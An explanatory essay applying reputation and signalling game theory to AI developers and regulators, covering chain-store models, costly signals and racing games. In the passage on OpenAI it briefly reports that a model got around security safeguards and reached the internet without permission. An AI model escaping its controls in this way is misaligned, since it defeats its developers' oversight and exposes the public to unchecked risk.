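# How a Developer's or Regulator's Demonstrated Resolve Affects Other Actors' Safety Commitments

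## What does it mean for a developer or a regulator to show resolve?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, announced that it was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Its rivals could slow down as well, carry on as before, or use the delay to get ahead.

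When a developer keeps or drops an expensive safety promise, or a regulator punishes a violation or lets it pass, other developers and governments see it and may change how they treat their own promises. Political scientists studied a similar problem during the Cold War, when the promises were military and the worry was that backing down in one place would invite a challenge in another. It is far from clear whether their conclusions apply to AI companies, partly because "resolve" can mean two rather different things.

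### Resolve, reputation and credibility

*Reputation and Status as Motives for War* (Dafoe, Renshon and Huth, 2014) argues that "semantic confusion" has held back the study of reputation between states. The terms are just as easy to confuse when people apply them to AI companies, so an everyday example helps define them.

Suppose a bus company announces that no bus will leave the depot if it has failed that morning's brake check. This is a safety commitment. In AI, the term means a public undertaking to test, secure, delay or withhold a system under stated conditions, whether the developer volunteers it or a law requires it. The stated conditions matter most because they let other people check whether the commitment has been kept. If the bus company had said only that it takes brakes seriously, no one could tell whether it had broken its word.

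Resolve is an actor's willingness to do what it said it would do even when that hurts its own interests. A bus company that has promised to run only buses that pass a safety check shows resolve when a third of its fleet fails and it keeps those buses parked, despite the disruption to its service. If every bus passes, keeping the promise doesn't demonstrate resolve, because a company without any would also run all its buses. Theorists use the term "costly signal" for an act that an actor without resolve would lose too much by imitating. An actor's resolve can change over time because it depends on how much the actor cares about what it promised and how much it would lose by keeping the promise at that moment. The same company may therefore keep its promise when demand is low and break it when demand is high.

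Reputation is what observers believe about an actor's character or interests because of its past conduct. Regular passengers remember the parked buses and expect the company to do the same next time. Dafoe and colleagues note that it often helps to specify what a reputation is for and in whose eyes. One actor can have several reputations at once. Passengers may think the bus company is careful while its competitor thinks it is slow. They also distinguish a reputation for resolve, which is a reputation for not backing down in a certain class of disputes, from a "signaling reputation", which is a reputation for doing what one says one will do. An AI developer that has never promised to delay anything can have an unblemished signaling reputation and still give nobody any reason to expect restraint.

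Another unanswered question, according to Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, is whether reputations attach to leaders, states or other actors. The question also applies to AI companies. Anthropic's delay became public in an essay on the personal website of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An observer could reasonably take it as information about the company or about Amodei himself, who might some day leave.

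Credibility is the probability that observers assign to an actor carrying out a threat or promise. If a passenger thinks there is a 90% chance that a bus company will keep its faulty buses parked tomorrow, the company's promise has a credibility of 0.9 for that passenger. Reputation affects this probability, but so do other things. A new bus company with no record may be quite believable if its insurer would refuse to pay out after a crash. The political scientist Joshua Byun makes a related argument about states in a Cato Institute programme, using survey data to dispute the idea that a country needs a reputation for resolve to be credible. A contrasting view, which a writer in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, calls the "take-action reputation" theory, is that an actor's threats stop working if it has failed to follow through on past commitments. *Redefining the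 Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of recent books, describes growing agreement among scholars that reputation matters, with more research now examining when observers rely on it.

An enforcer can prove its resolve beyond doubt and still not change a firm's behaviour if the penalty is too small. Let *p* be the credibility of a fine, *F* its size and *G* what a firm gains by breaking the rule. A firm that cares only about money complies when *p* × *F* is greater than *G*. If skipping the brake checks saves the bus company £5,000 a week and the fine is £1,000 a week, the company will skip them even if it fully believes the inspector's threat (*p* = 1).

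### Punishing others and holding oneself back

An inspector shows resolve by fining a bus company for running a bus with bad brakes, and a company shows resolve by keeping such a bus parked. Observers have different reasons to care about each.

Resolve to punish is a willingness to accept losses in order to sanction someone else's violation. It mainly concerns regulators and governments, which may face legal fees, political opposition and the risk that a valuable company moves elsewhere. Resolve to hold back is a willingness to accept losses in order to keep one's own safety promise, for instance by delaying a model. It mainly concerns developers, though a government with its own AI projects can also hold back, and a developer can punish a cheating rival by refusing to work with it. The literature on war allows for both. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish coercive reputations, such as one for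 ruthless retaliation, from cooperative ones, such as one for complying with treaties, repaying debt or being a reliable ally. But they point out that "reputation", used without qualification, often means a reputation for resolve in the eyes of potential opponents. Lessons about standing up to an opponent may therefore not apply well to a company that has postponed a training run.

When the inspector fines the first bus company, a second company watching learns something about how it would be treated itself. If it reacts at all, it will probably check its brakes more carefully, though it may do nothing if it thinks the inspector had a grudge or only visits big firms. When the first company voluntarily keeps its buses in the depot, the second learns that passengers are waiting without a bus. It might check its own brakes because passengers have started asking about them. It might also run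 extra services for the waiting passengers.

The second company's response depends largely on why it was cutting corners. If it skipped its checks only for fear of losing passengers to a less careful competitor, it can now do them without that fear. If it simply wants more passengers, it can try to take the first company's, and the more firmly it believes that the first company will stay parked, the more safely it can plan around that. The belief that the first company will keep its promise can therefore make an observer more careful or less careful. The belief that the inspector will keep his promise has little or none of this ambiguity.

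An inspector's failure of resolve also has different effects from a bus company's. An inspector who lets a breach pass leads every company to expect less punishment for breaches. A bus company that abandons its brake rule gives the others an excuse to abandon theirs, but it also removes the unserved stops that had tempted them to run more buses.

### What counts as a response

The outcome to explain is whether another actor adopts a safety commitment, keeps the one it has, weakens it or drops it. An actor can weaken a commitment by changing its details, such as by raising the threshold at which it applies or adding an exception for when a competitor has pulled ahead. Keeping a commitment is the hardest outcome to observe. If a developer was about to abandon its tests but changed its mind because a rival had stood firm, outsiders would see no change. Two actors that move the same way in the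 same week may also appear to be imitating each other when both are reacting to something else, such as a serious incident or a new law.

An actor can also adopt the language of a commitment without making the sacrifice it requires, which makes adoptions easy to miscount. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued for slowing down. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, along with shared safety standards, as *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported. OpenAI gave up very little by publishing an essay. But it had already made a real sacrifice in September, when it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without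 permission. Counting the essay as a case of OpenAI following Anthropic would overstate Anthropic's influence, while dismissing OpenAI as all talk would ignore the September delay, which was a response to its own security failure.

An actor can show resolve through several kinds of sacrifice. Newspapers noticed the delay to Anthropic's next model, but *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that more than 100 Anthropic staff are moving to safety work. Public statements give outsiders something to hold a company to and make a later retreat visible, but they are much weaker evidence than such sacrifices that one actor's resolve has changed another's conduct.

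### The actors and their promises

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have not always agreed on whether to rely on the resolve of developers or of governments. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development and that the company would help build the systems for a credible pause. OpenAI said that week that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately settle the rules. Anthropic's position leaves more room for developers to hold back together, while OpenAI's relies more on states to make and enforce rules. The two positions have since moved closer, at least on paper, because much of Amodei's November essay outlines legislation.

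Governments write the laws and deal with other governments, while regulators apply the laws and decide which violations to pursue. In AI, the number of firms a regulator could penalize can be small. According to Lawfare, two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apply to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, though startups dispute whether the threshold spares them the burden of compliance. If a regulator fined one firm under either law, only a handful of others would have direct reason to reassess the risk of violating it.

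Outside evaluators test models or inspect a developer's practices. ABC News reported that one of them, the Californian nonprofit METR, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. Amodei wants to go further and use embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its employees. He says that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else and has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators matter here because, as Dafoe and colleagues stress, many kinds of reputation depend on how far the public can observe the behaviour in question. Much of what a developer promises to do, such as running a test properly or keeping a model secure, happens out of its rivals' sight.

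Most developers' promises are in a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what precautions it will take before continuing if it finds them. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon, rather than waiting for proof.

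The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a scientific review with advisers from 30 countries, counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. It describes the frameworks' contents as measures that developers "intend to implement" as their models improve. The next edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. So for most of what the frameworks contain, a company that changes its mind faces embarrassment more than a penalty. The number of frameworks therefore doesn't show how many companies would keep to them if doing so hurt their business.

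### How one actor's conduct reaches another

There are four main routes by which one actor's show of resolve, or lack of it, could affect somebody else's commitment.

- Beliefs about punishment: a developer that sees a regulator fine a competitor may raise its estimate of what its own violation would cost.
- Beliefs about what rivals will do: a developer that sees another hold back revises its guess about whether it would be alone, or overtaken, if it did the same.
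- Changed payoffs: a delay gives up some of a market lead to rivals but may draw staff and customers to the firm that delayed, so the rewards for each choice shift even if nobody has learned anything about anyone's character.
- Norms and political cover: once one actor has done something in public, others find it easier to defend doing likewise to their shareholders or voters, and this goes for retreats as well as for promises.

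Amodei's theory of how Anthropic influences its industry, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies mostly on the last two routes. He says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell that to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar dynamic with customers and the media.

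The mechanism is plausible, and easy enough to use that one would expect a company to try it. But this is a chief executive's account of his own firm's good influence, and a competitor could count as "interested" just by publishing a policy. Amodei also concedes a tension in the theory. A leading company is better able to raise its competitors' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If it slows down to set an example, it risks losing some of the lead that made its example influential.

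## Why should one firm act make later threats and promises believable?

During the Cold War, the United States took serious risks over places that mattered little to it in themselves. One was Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chinese Nationalist troops held against the Communist mainland. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Thomas Schelling suspected that the United States had no real wish to fight for Quemoy. But once the island was in dispute, giving it up under pressure would have affected what China expected the United States to do elsewhere.

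Schelling called this the interdependence of commitments. A country has to react in one place because otherwise its opponent will not believe that it would react in another. He imagined the United States letting the Soviet Union take California and then fighting with full force for Texas. He argued that giving up California would have virtually told the Soviets they could have Texas too.

Schelling thought a country's reputation mattered most among potential aggressors. He thought it would be bad if Europeans or Latin Americans came to see the United States as cowardly, but far worse if Soviet leaders did. In AI regulation, the equivalent group is developers that have not yet broken a rule. By Schelling's standard, a fine would fail if it impressed journalists but not those developers.

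His argument is plausible but incomplete. By the time the Soviets try to take Texas, California is already lost, and the United States has to decide whether Texas is worth a war. It isn't obvious why how it responded over California should affect that decision, or anyone's prediction of it.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten formalized this gap in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1974). A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town one rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest.

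The same game describes a regulator facing a series of developers, each tempted to break a safety commitment. Suppose that the regulator is worse off punishing a violation than letting it pass, that everyone knows this, and that everyone knows which developer comes last. If the last developer breaks its commitment, the regulator has no later developers to deter, so it lets the violation pass. The last developer can predict this, so it breaks its commitment.

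Punishing the second-to-last developer would be worthwhile only if it scared the last developer into complying, but the last developer will violate anyway. The regulator therefore lets this violation pass as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, back to the first. However long the series, every developer violates and the regulator never punishes anyone.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even if the regulator had punished every violator so far, the next developer would still expect leniency, because no record could weaken its confidence in the backward reasoning. Selten did not think people would behave this way. He described a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory, and suggested that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

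The paradox holds only if the series of developers ends and everyone has full information. If the series never ends, there is always another developer to deter, and Milgrom and Roberts show that a threat to punish can then be credible. But the endless game has many other equilibria (an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone), so the theory no longer predicts which one will occur. Dropping the assumption of full information gives a more precise prediction.

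### What a little doubt changes

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the assumption that everyone knows which round is last but made observers unsure what the enforcer wants. The enforcer might be "strong", meaning that it would rather fight than give in even when nobody is watching. A regulator could be strong because its head believes in the law, or because its staff win promotion by punishing violators. Milgrom and Roberts, working independently, allowed a small chance that the enforcer follows a simple rule such as always fighting.

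Suppose a regulator will deal with two developers, Alder and then Birch, and with nobody after that. Each developer has made a safety commitment that it would profit from breaking, and the fine for breaking it is twice the profit. By the rule in the previous section, each complies if it puts the chance of punishment above 1/2 and violates if below. Both initially believe there is a 0.3 chance that the regulator is tough. Otherwise it is weak, meaning that the act of punishing, taken by itself, leaves it worse off. Birch sees what happens to Alder.

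Only a tough regulator punishes the last violation, so Birch violates if it thinks the regulator is less than 50% likely to be tough. Birch's belief starts at 30%, and if nothing changes it, Birch violates.

Suppose Alder violates and the regulator is weak. If weak regulators always let Alder's violation pass, a punishment would prove that the regulator was tough, and Birch would certainly comply. A weak regulator would then want to punish Alder to pass for a tough one. But if weak regulators always punished Alder, Birch would learn nothing from the punishment. Its belief that the regulator is tough would stay at 0.3, so it would violate, and the weak regulator would be worse off for having punished Alder.

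So neither course can be what everybody expects. In equilibrium the weak regulator punishes Alder with some probability *x* that Birch cannot improve on by guessing, and this probability has to leave Birch exactly undecided after it sees a punishment. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives Birch's new belief as the chance of a tough regulator punishing divided by the chance of any regulator punishing:

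0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*) = 1/2, so *x* = 3/7.

Alder can do this calculation too. Its chance of punishment is 0.3 (the regulator is tough) plus 0.7 × 3/7 (the regulator is weak but punishes anyway), which comes to 0.6. That is above 1/2, so Alder complies. If Alder were the only developer, a weak regulator would have no reason to pretend to be tough, so the chance of punishment would be 0.3 and Alder would violate.

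The weak regulator also has to be willing to leave its choice to chance. Let *c* be what it loses by punishing Alder, *v* what it gains if Birch complies rather than getting away with a violation, and *q* the probability that Birch complies after seeing a punishment. Punishing Alder brings the regulator *qv* − *c* on average. Letting Alder's violation pass brings nothing, since Birch then knows that the regulator is weak and violates too. The regulator is willing to leave the choice to chance only when these are equal, so *q* = *c*/*v*, and *v* must be at least as large as *c*. If *v* is four times *c*, for instance, Birch complies a quarter of the time after seeing a punishment. If *v* were smaller than *c*, even certain compliance by Birch wouldn't make up for the loss from punishing Alder. Alder would then face only the 0.3 chance of punishment and would violate.

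| What Birch sees | Birch's belief that the regulator is tough | What Birch does |
|---|---|---|
| Alder complies | 0.3 | Violates |
| Alder violates and the regulator punishes it | 0.5 | Complies with probability *c*/*v* |
| Alder violates and the regulator lets it pass | 0 | Violates |

If Alder complies, Birch learns nothing about whether the regulator is tough, because tough and weak regulators both do nothing when there is no violation. Birch still believes there is a 0.3 probability that the regulator is tough, so it violates, with a 70% chance of going unpunished. Deterring Alder did not strengthen the regulator's reputation. A spotless record of compliance is also hard for outsiders to interpret, since a regulator that has never punished anybody may be either much feared or untested.

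Punishing a violation raises Birch's belief that the regulator is tough from 0.3 to 0.5, while letting it pass cuts that belief to zero. It falls to zero because a tough regulator in the model punishes every violation. Real regulators also drop cases for other reasons, such as thin evidence or too few lawyers, so an observer who knows this should treat a single dropped case as much weaker proof that the regulator isn't tough.

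Alder may violate if the regulator starts with a worse reputation. With a prior of 0.2, the weak regulator punishes with probability 1/4 and Alder's total risk of punishment is only 0.4, so it violates. If the regulator then punishes it, Birch's belief rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so a less feared regulator has more to gain from a single fine.

### How far the result stretches

The cut-off for deterring Alder in this example is a prior probability of 1/4 that the regulator is tough, and it halves with each developer added to the queue. With ten developers to go, a probability of about one in a thousand is enough to deter the next one. A weak regulator with that many cases ahead would certainly punish, because one lenient act would lose it the compliance of nearly every later developer.

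An enforcer can benefit from a reputation for toughness even though only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Kreps and Wilson found that the equilibrium is the same whether the enforcer faces a series of different opponents or a single opponent repeatedly. The incentive to act tough depends on how many more chances the enforcer will have to show its toughness. A regulator that reviews every new model from three companies has many more such chances than one that brings a single case in a decade.

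When a regulator deals repeatedly with the same few companies, a company may want a reputation too. Kreps and Wilson showed that when each side is unsure about the other, the game becomes a version of chicken. Each side keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in, even when both are almost certain to lose money in the short run. A large developer might therefore contest a small fine at great expense to persuade the regulator that every later fine would be as much trouble.

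Reputation needs very little doubt to work. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that it can work even if every developer knows the regulator is weak, provided that each is unsure whether the others know. The weak regulator may then punish one developer to keep up appearances in front of the rest, and a developer that expects this has reason to comply. Milgrom and Roberts add that as the initial doubt shrinks towards zero, so does the chance of seeing an actual fight, but the chance that reputation deters does not. Reputation could therefore be deterring developers even when researchers find very few fights to count.

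The result depends on observers taking punishment as a sign of toughness. Kreps and Wilson describe another equilibrium in which fighting makes the enforcer look weaker, so even a strong enforcer avoids it. They set this equilibrium aside as not very sensible, which seems fair for most fines. But developers could conceivably take a sudden, heavy penalty as a sign that the regulator is nervous, in which case the model's prediction would fail.

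### Two ways of paying to be believed

Regulators and developers can show their resolve before any violation occurs. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two costly signals that leaders can send in advance. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer a loss later if they fail to follow through. His example was a public threat that voters would punish a leader for abandoning. They can also sink costs by spending something now that they will not get back whatever happens, and here his example was the expense of mobilizing troops.

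A developer can tie its hands by publishing a safety framework. If it breaks the promises in the framework, staff who joined because of them may leave, and customers may complain. Like a fine, these losses deter the developer only if they exceed what it would gain by breaking its word. If they do, it has reason to keep its promises even if it cares nothing about safety.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is closer to a sunk cost. The company cannot recover the lost weeks if it later abandons its caution. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the delay hurt it, since six weeks would matter little to a company that was still waiting for its computer chips.

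Sinking costs and tying hands persuade in different ways. Lisa Martin, in *International Institutions* (2010), credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which scholars had often confused. In the example of Alder and Birch, sinking costs would raise the 0.3 probability that the developers assign to the regulator being tough, while tying hands would change what a weak regulator wants to do. If letting a violation pass led to a humiliating hearing in parliament that was worse for the regulator than punishing Birch, even a weak regulator would punish, and Birch would comply without learning whether the regulator is tough.

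Schelling made a similar point about the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which Congress backed the defence of what is now Taiwan. He thought the resolution deepened an obligation the United States already had, by making a retreat more humiliating. But he warned that Congress would "cheapen the currency" if it passed such a resolution for every small territory. He also thought that an opponent will expect a country to use any loophole it has left itself. When the Berlin Wall went up, the West could interpret its vague commitment to the whole city as not requiring force, and it did. A safety framework that lists what a developer "intends" to do leaves the developer a similar loophole.

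In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff by sending either signal and then failing to follow through. That rule would be very useful to anyone watching AI companies, but it seems to depend on modeling the two signals separately. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005), Branislav Slantchev notes that mobilizing an army sends both signals at once. It costs money whether or not there is a war, and it makes fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. When he included both effects in one model, bluffing became possible.

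Many safety measures likewise use up resources now and make later promises easier to keep. When Anthropic moves more than 100 people to safety work, it gives up whatever else they would have built, but it can finish later safety tests faster. Slantchev's result comes from a model of war and may not hold for companies. It is still a reason not to treat a large expense as proof that a developer will keep its word when the next AI model is ready.

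### Patience and hidden conduct

The chain-store models are about threats, but a developer's safety promise is more like the bus company's promise to check its brakes. In both cases, the people watching want to know whether they can trust the promise.

*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) contains a numerical game that fits this case well. Each morning the company either checks its brakes or cuts corners, and passengers decide whether to ride without knowing which it did. If they ride, the company earns 3 by cutting corners and 2 by checking. If they stay at home, it earns 1 by cutting corners and 0 by checking. Passengers ride if they think the chance that the company checked is above 1/2. On any single day the company does better by cutting corners, whatever the passengers do. Passengers know this, so they stay at home and the company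 earns 1. If it could bind itself to check every morning, they would ride and it would earn 2.

A reputation can substitute for a binding commitment. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved this for a long-lived player that meets a series of short-lived ones. If observers think there is some chance, however small, that the player is the kind that always keeps the commitment it would most like to be held to, then in every equilibrium a sufficiently patient player earns close to what it would earn if it were bound. In the bus example, a patient company would average close to 2. The result doesn't cover an impatient company, because it may prefer earning 3 on one day to earning 2 a day over a long period.

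Levine and Fudenberg qualify the result for games in which one side moves before the other, because different strategies may then look the same to observers. For example, observers cannot tell whether Alder and Birch's regulator is tough or weak as long as everybody complies.

The problem is more serious if observers cannot see what the company does. Suppose passengers see only whether the bus brakes smoothly, and even a well-checked bus sometimes jolts. Cripps and colleagues show that in such a game the company cannot keep its reputation forever, because passengers will, with probability one, eventually learn whether it is committed or an ordinary company that checks its brakes only when doing so is profitable.

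If passengers expected an ordinary company to check its brakes every morning, just as a committed company does, they could not tell from a jolt which kind of company it was. A jolt would therefore not reduce their trust, and the ordinary company would have no reason to check. So it must skip the check on some mornings, which leads to slightly more jolts than a committed company would have. Over a long enough period, passengers can tell from the difference that the company is not committed.

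A good reputation makes it more tempting to skip checks. Suppose passengers are 99% sure that the company is committed to checking its buses, and that a checked bus jolts 10% of the time and an unchecked one 70% of the time. Even if passengers assume that an uncommitted company never checks, one jolt lowers their confidence only to about 93%, and they keep riding. Each skipped check does the company little harm, so it can skip many, and together they ruin it.

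This is consistent with Levine and Fudenberg's result, which concerns the company's average earnings counted from the beginning. Those can be high even if its reputation eventually collapses. The proof by Cripps and colleagues also doesn't establish when the collapse will happen. Most AI safety frameworks are only a year or two old, so their developers' reputations may last for a long time yet.

Cripps and colleagues note that permanent reputations are possible under perfect monitoring, because the first breach exposes the company and it loses trust at once. This suggests that some of a developer's promises can support a lasting reputation better than others. Everyone can see whether a model came out in January, but few people outside the company can see whether it tested that model carefully or hurried, and a worrying test result may have an innocent explanation. So if a developer has kept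 to its announced delays, its reputation for keeping them should last longer than its reputation for careful testing. A regulator's fines are also public, though its decisions not to investigate usually aren't.

### Whose reputation is it?

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation could last despite poor visibility if observers think the actor itself may have changed. If passengers suspect that the bus company might have new owners, they never become completely sure of the company, and it has to keep proving itself. AI companies change their leaders, investors and priorities often enough for this to be realistic. But observers must then decide whether a past act was evidence about the company itself or only about those who ran it at the time.

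Others may attribute the firm act to the leader who took it. A leader who expects to leave soon has less to gain from a reputation, much like the regulator facing its last developer. In Kreps and Wilson's model, if a weak enforcer gains four times as much from deterring a violation as it loses by punishing one, it gives in at the first challenge when it values the next case at less than a fifth of the present one. An official in the last months of a job could easily be that impatient, and a developer that knew the official was leaving would have reason to wait.

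A reputation that belongs to the organisation avoids some of this. *Kreps (1990)* (2016), a set of study notes on David Kreps' later work on corporate culture, describes his contribution as separating an identity from the entity behind it, so that a reputation can last a long time. A new chief executive who takes over a trusted name has a valuable reputation to protect from the first day. Rivals who attribute Anthropic's delay to its culture rather than to Amodei should therefore expect similar behaviour from his successor.

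Observers may also think a reputation applies only to a particular issue. The models ignore this possibility because the enforcer plays the same game each time, so whatever Birch learns from Alder's case applies to Birch's own. Schelling, by contrast, thought that the United States had to get its opponents to "identify" it with a distant country before a failure there would make its commitments elsewhere less believable, and that neither side could fully control whether this happened. He thought treaties helped, but doubted that any number of them would make opponents identify the United States with Pakistan as closely as with Britain.

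Political scientists have looked at real crises for evidence on whether people carry such lessons from one dispute to another. A regulator faces the same problem in practice. If it fines Alder for filing a safety report late, Birch may conclude only that the regulator is strict about paperwork. Birch could then reasonably leave its estimate at 0.3 when deciding whether to release a dangerous model that it has not properly tested.

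## If one developer holds back, does theory expect rivals to follow or to speed up?

Suppose Alder, one of the two developers in the previous section, publicly delays a model after a worrying safety test. Its rival Birch then raises its estimate of the chance that Alder will hold back in the next round of development from 0.3 to 0.6. There is no regulator this time, so Birch only has to work out whether it would gain more by also holding back or by racing. Depending on the payoffs, Alder's delay can slow Birch down, speed it up or make no difference.

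### One delay in three games

Three games from game theory might describe Birch's choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. In an assurance game, each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a game of chicken, each wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races.

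| Birch's payoffs | Both hold back | Birch holds back alone | Birch races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

Birch weighs each payoff by how likely it thinks Alder is to hold back. In the assurance game at a belief of 0.3, holding back brings 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.9 on average, and racing brings 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, so Birch races. At a belief of 0.6, holding back brings 1.8 and racing 1.6, so Birch holds back. The same sums for all three games give these results:

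| Game | Belief 0.3: hold back / race | Belief 0.6: hold back / race | Effect of Alder's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.9 / 1.9 | 1.8 / 2.8 | None: Birch races anyway |
| Assurance game | 0.9 / 1.3 | 1.8 / 1.6 | Birch switches to holding back |
| Chicken | 1.6 / 1.2 | 2.2 / 2.4 | Birch switches to racing |

Alder's reputation for restraint therefore helps it in only one of these games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reputation raises Birch's payoff without changing what Birch does. In chicken, it hurts Alder, which would do better if Birch thought it reckless.

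People who discuss AI usually describe competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the labs' position a "classic" case, because any lab that slowed down alone would risk defeat. But holding back alone is also the worst outcome in the assurance game. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it were sure its rivals had stopped.

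*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were sure to join. He replied, "I think so," and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed. Their answers fit an assurance game, in which each developer prefers to stop if the others do. But they are weak evidence, because they committed neither man to anything. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma, who would prefer to continue while the others stopped, would have reason to give the same answer in the hope of getting them to stop.

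*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also disputes the prisoner's dilemma reading. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper argues that racing towards it isn't in a developer's own interest, because racing makes opponents more likely to race too and haste carries its own risks.

### What decides which game it is

Rivals' response depends partly on whether a disaster would harm everyone. Take the prisoner's dilemma and suppose that both developers lose an amount *D* on average whenever at least one of them races. If *D* is greater than 1, the game becomes an assurance game, in which Birch does best by matching Alder's choice. If Alder holds back, Birch gets 3 by holding back and 4 − *D* by racing. If Alder races, Birch suffers the loss either way, so it gets −*D* by holding back and 1 − *D* by racing.

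In this new game, Birch holds back if it thinks the probability that Alder will hold back is above 1/*D*. If *D* is 2, the cut-off is 0.5 and Alder's delay changes Birch's decision. If *D* is 10, the cut-off is 0.1 and Birch would have held back even with a belief of 0.3. But if Birch is certain that Alder will race, no disaster is large enough to stop it from racing too. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about races in which coming second means a large loss: players may deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be.

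This assumes that two racing developers are no more dangerous than one. Two could well be more dangerous if each cuts its tests short to stay ahead of the other. Suppose that one racer causes an expected loss of 0.5 and two cause a loss of 2. Birch would then prefer to race if Alder holds back (a payoff of 3.5 rather than 3) but to hold back if Alder races (−0.5 rather than −1), which makes this a game of chicken.

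How easily a trailing developer can catch up also matters. A developer that held back might later hire its rival's staff or learn from its published research. If this raised Birch's payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1.5, Birch would hold back in the assurance game whatever it expected Alder to do. The same change would turn the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, in which Birch would hold back if it expected Alder to race, but race if it expected Alder to hold back. Easy catching up would probably also reduce Birch's payoff for racing alone, since Alder could catch up too. If that payoff also fell, from 4 to 2.5, Birch would again hold back whatever it expected Alder to do.

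### The size of the lead

Most formal work on AI races builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

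A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is "enmity". At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the top team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Overtaking is worthwhile when *s* − Δ is larger than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* is above Δ/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without making it worthwhile for the second team to overtake is therefore Δ/*e*.

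With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.4. If the leader raised this to 0.6, more than its lead allows, the second team would have a reason to win with less safety. It could do so with a safety level just under 0.4, which is better for it than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. A delay that used up half the lead would also halve the level of safety that the leader could then keep without being overtaken, to 0.2. This is a more exact version of Amodei's worry that a company that slows down to set an example may lose the lead that made others pay attention.

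Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity always makes the race safer and that fewer teams usually do. Less intuitively, they found that more information can make the race more dangerous, since a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to take risks. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 50% if each knows only its own, and about 52% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

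Teams in this model choose once, at the same time, so it cannot show how Birch would respond after seeing Alder slow down. That would take a model in which developers can see and react to each other's choices.

### Stopping when the other side is watching

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance a technology until they stop for good. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. When the leading firm develops its technology further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

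A firm whose rival has already stopped will stop too if the risk of continuing outweighs the gain, for example if another month of development would raise all its future profits by 1% but carry a 2% chance of ending them. If the rival is still developing, stopping doesn't remove the danger. So when the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if the other does, as in the assurance game, but when the risk is low, each keeps going whatever the other does.

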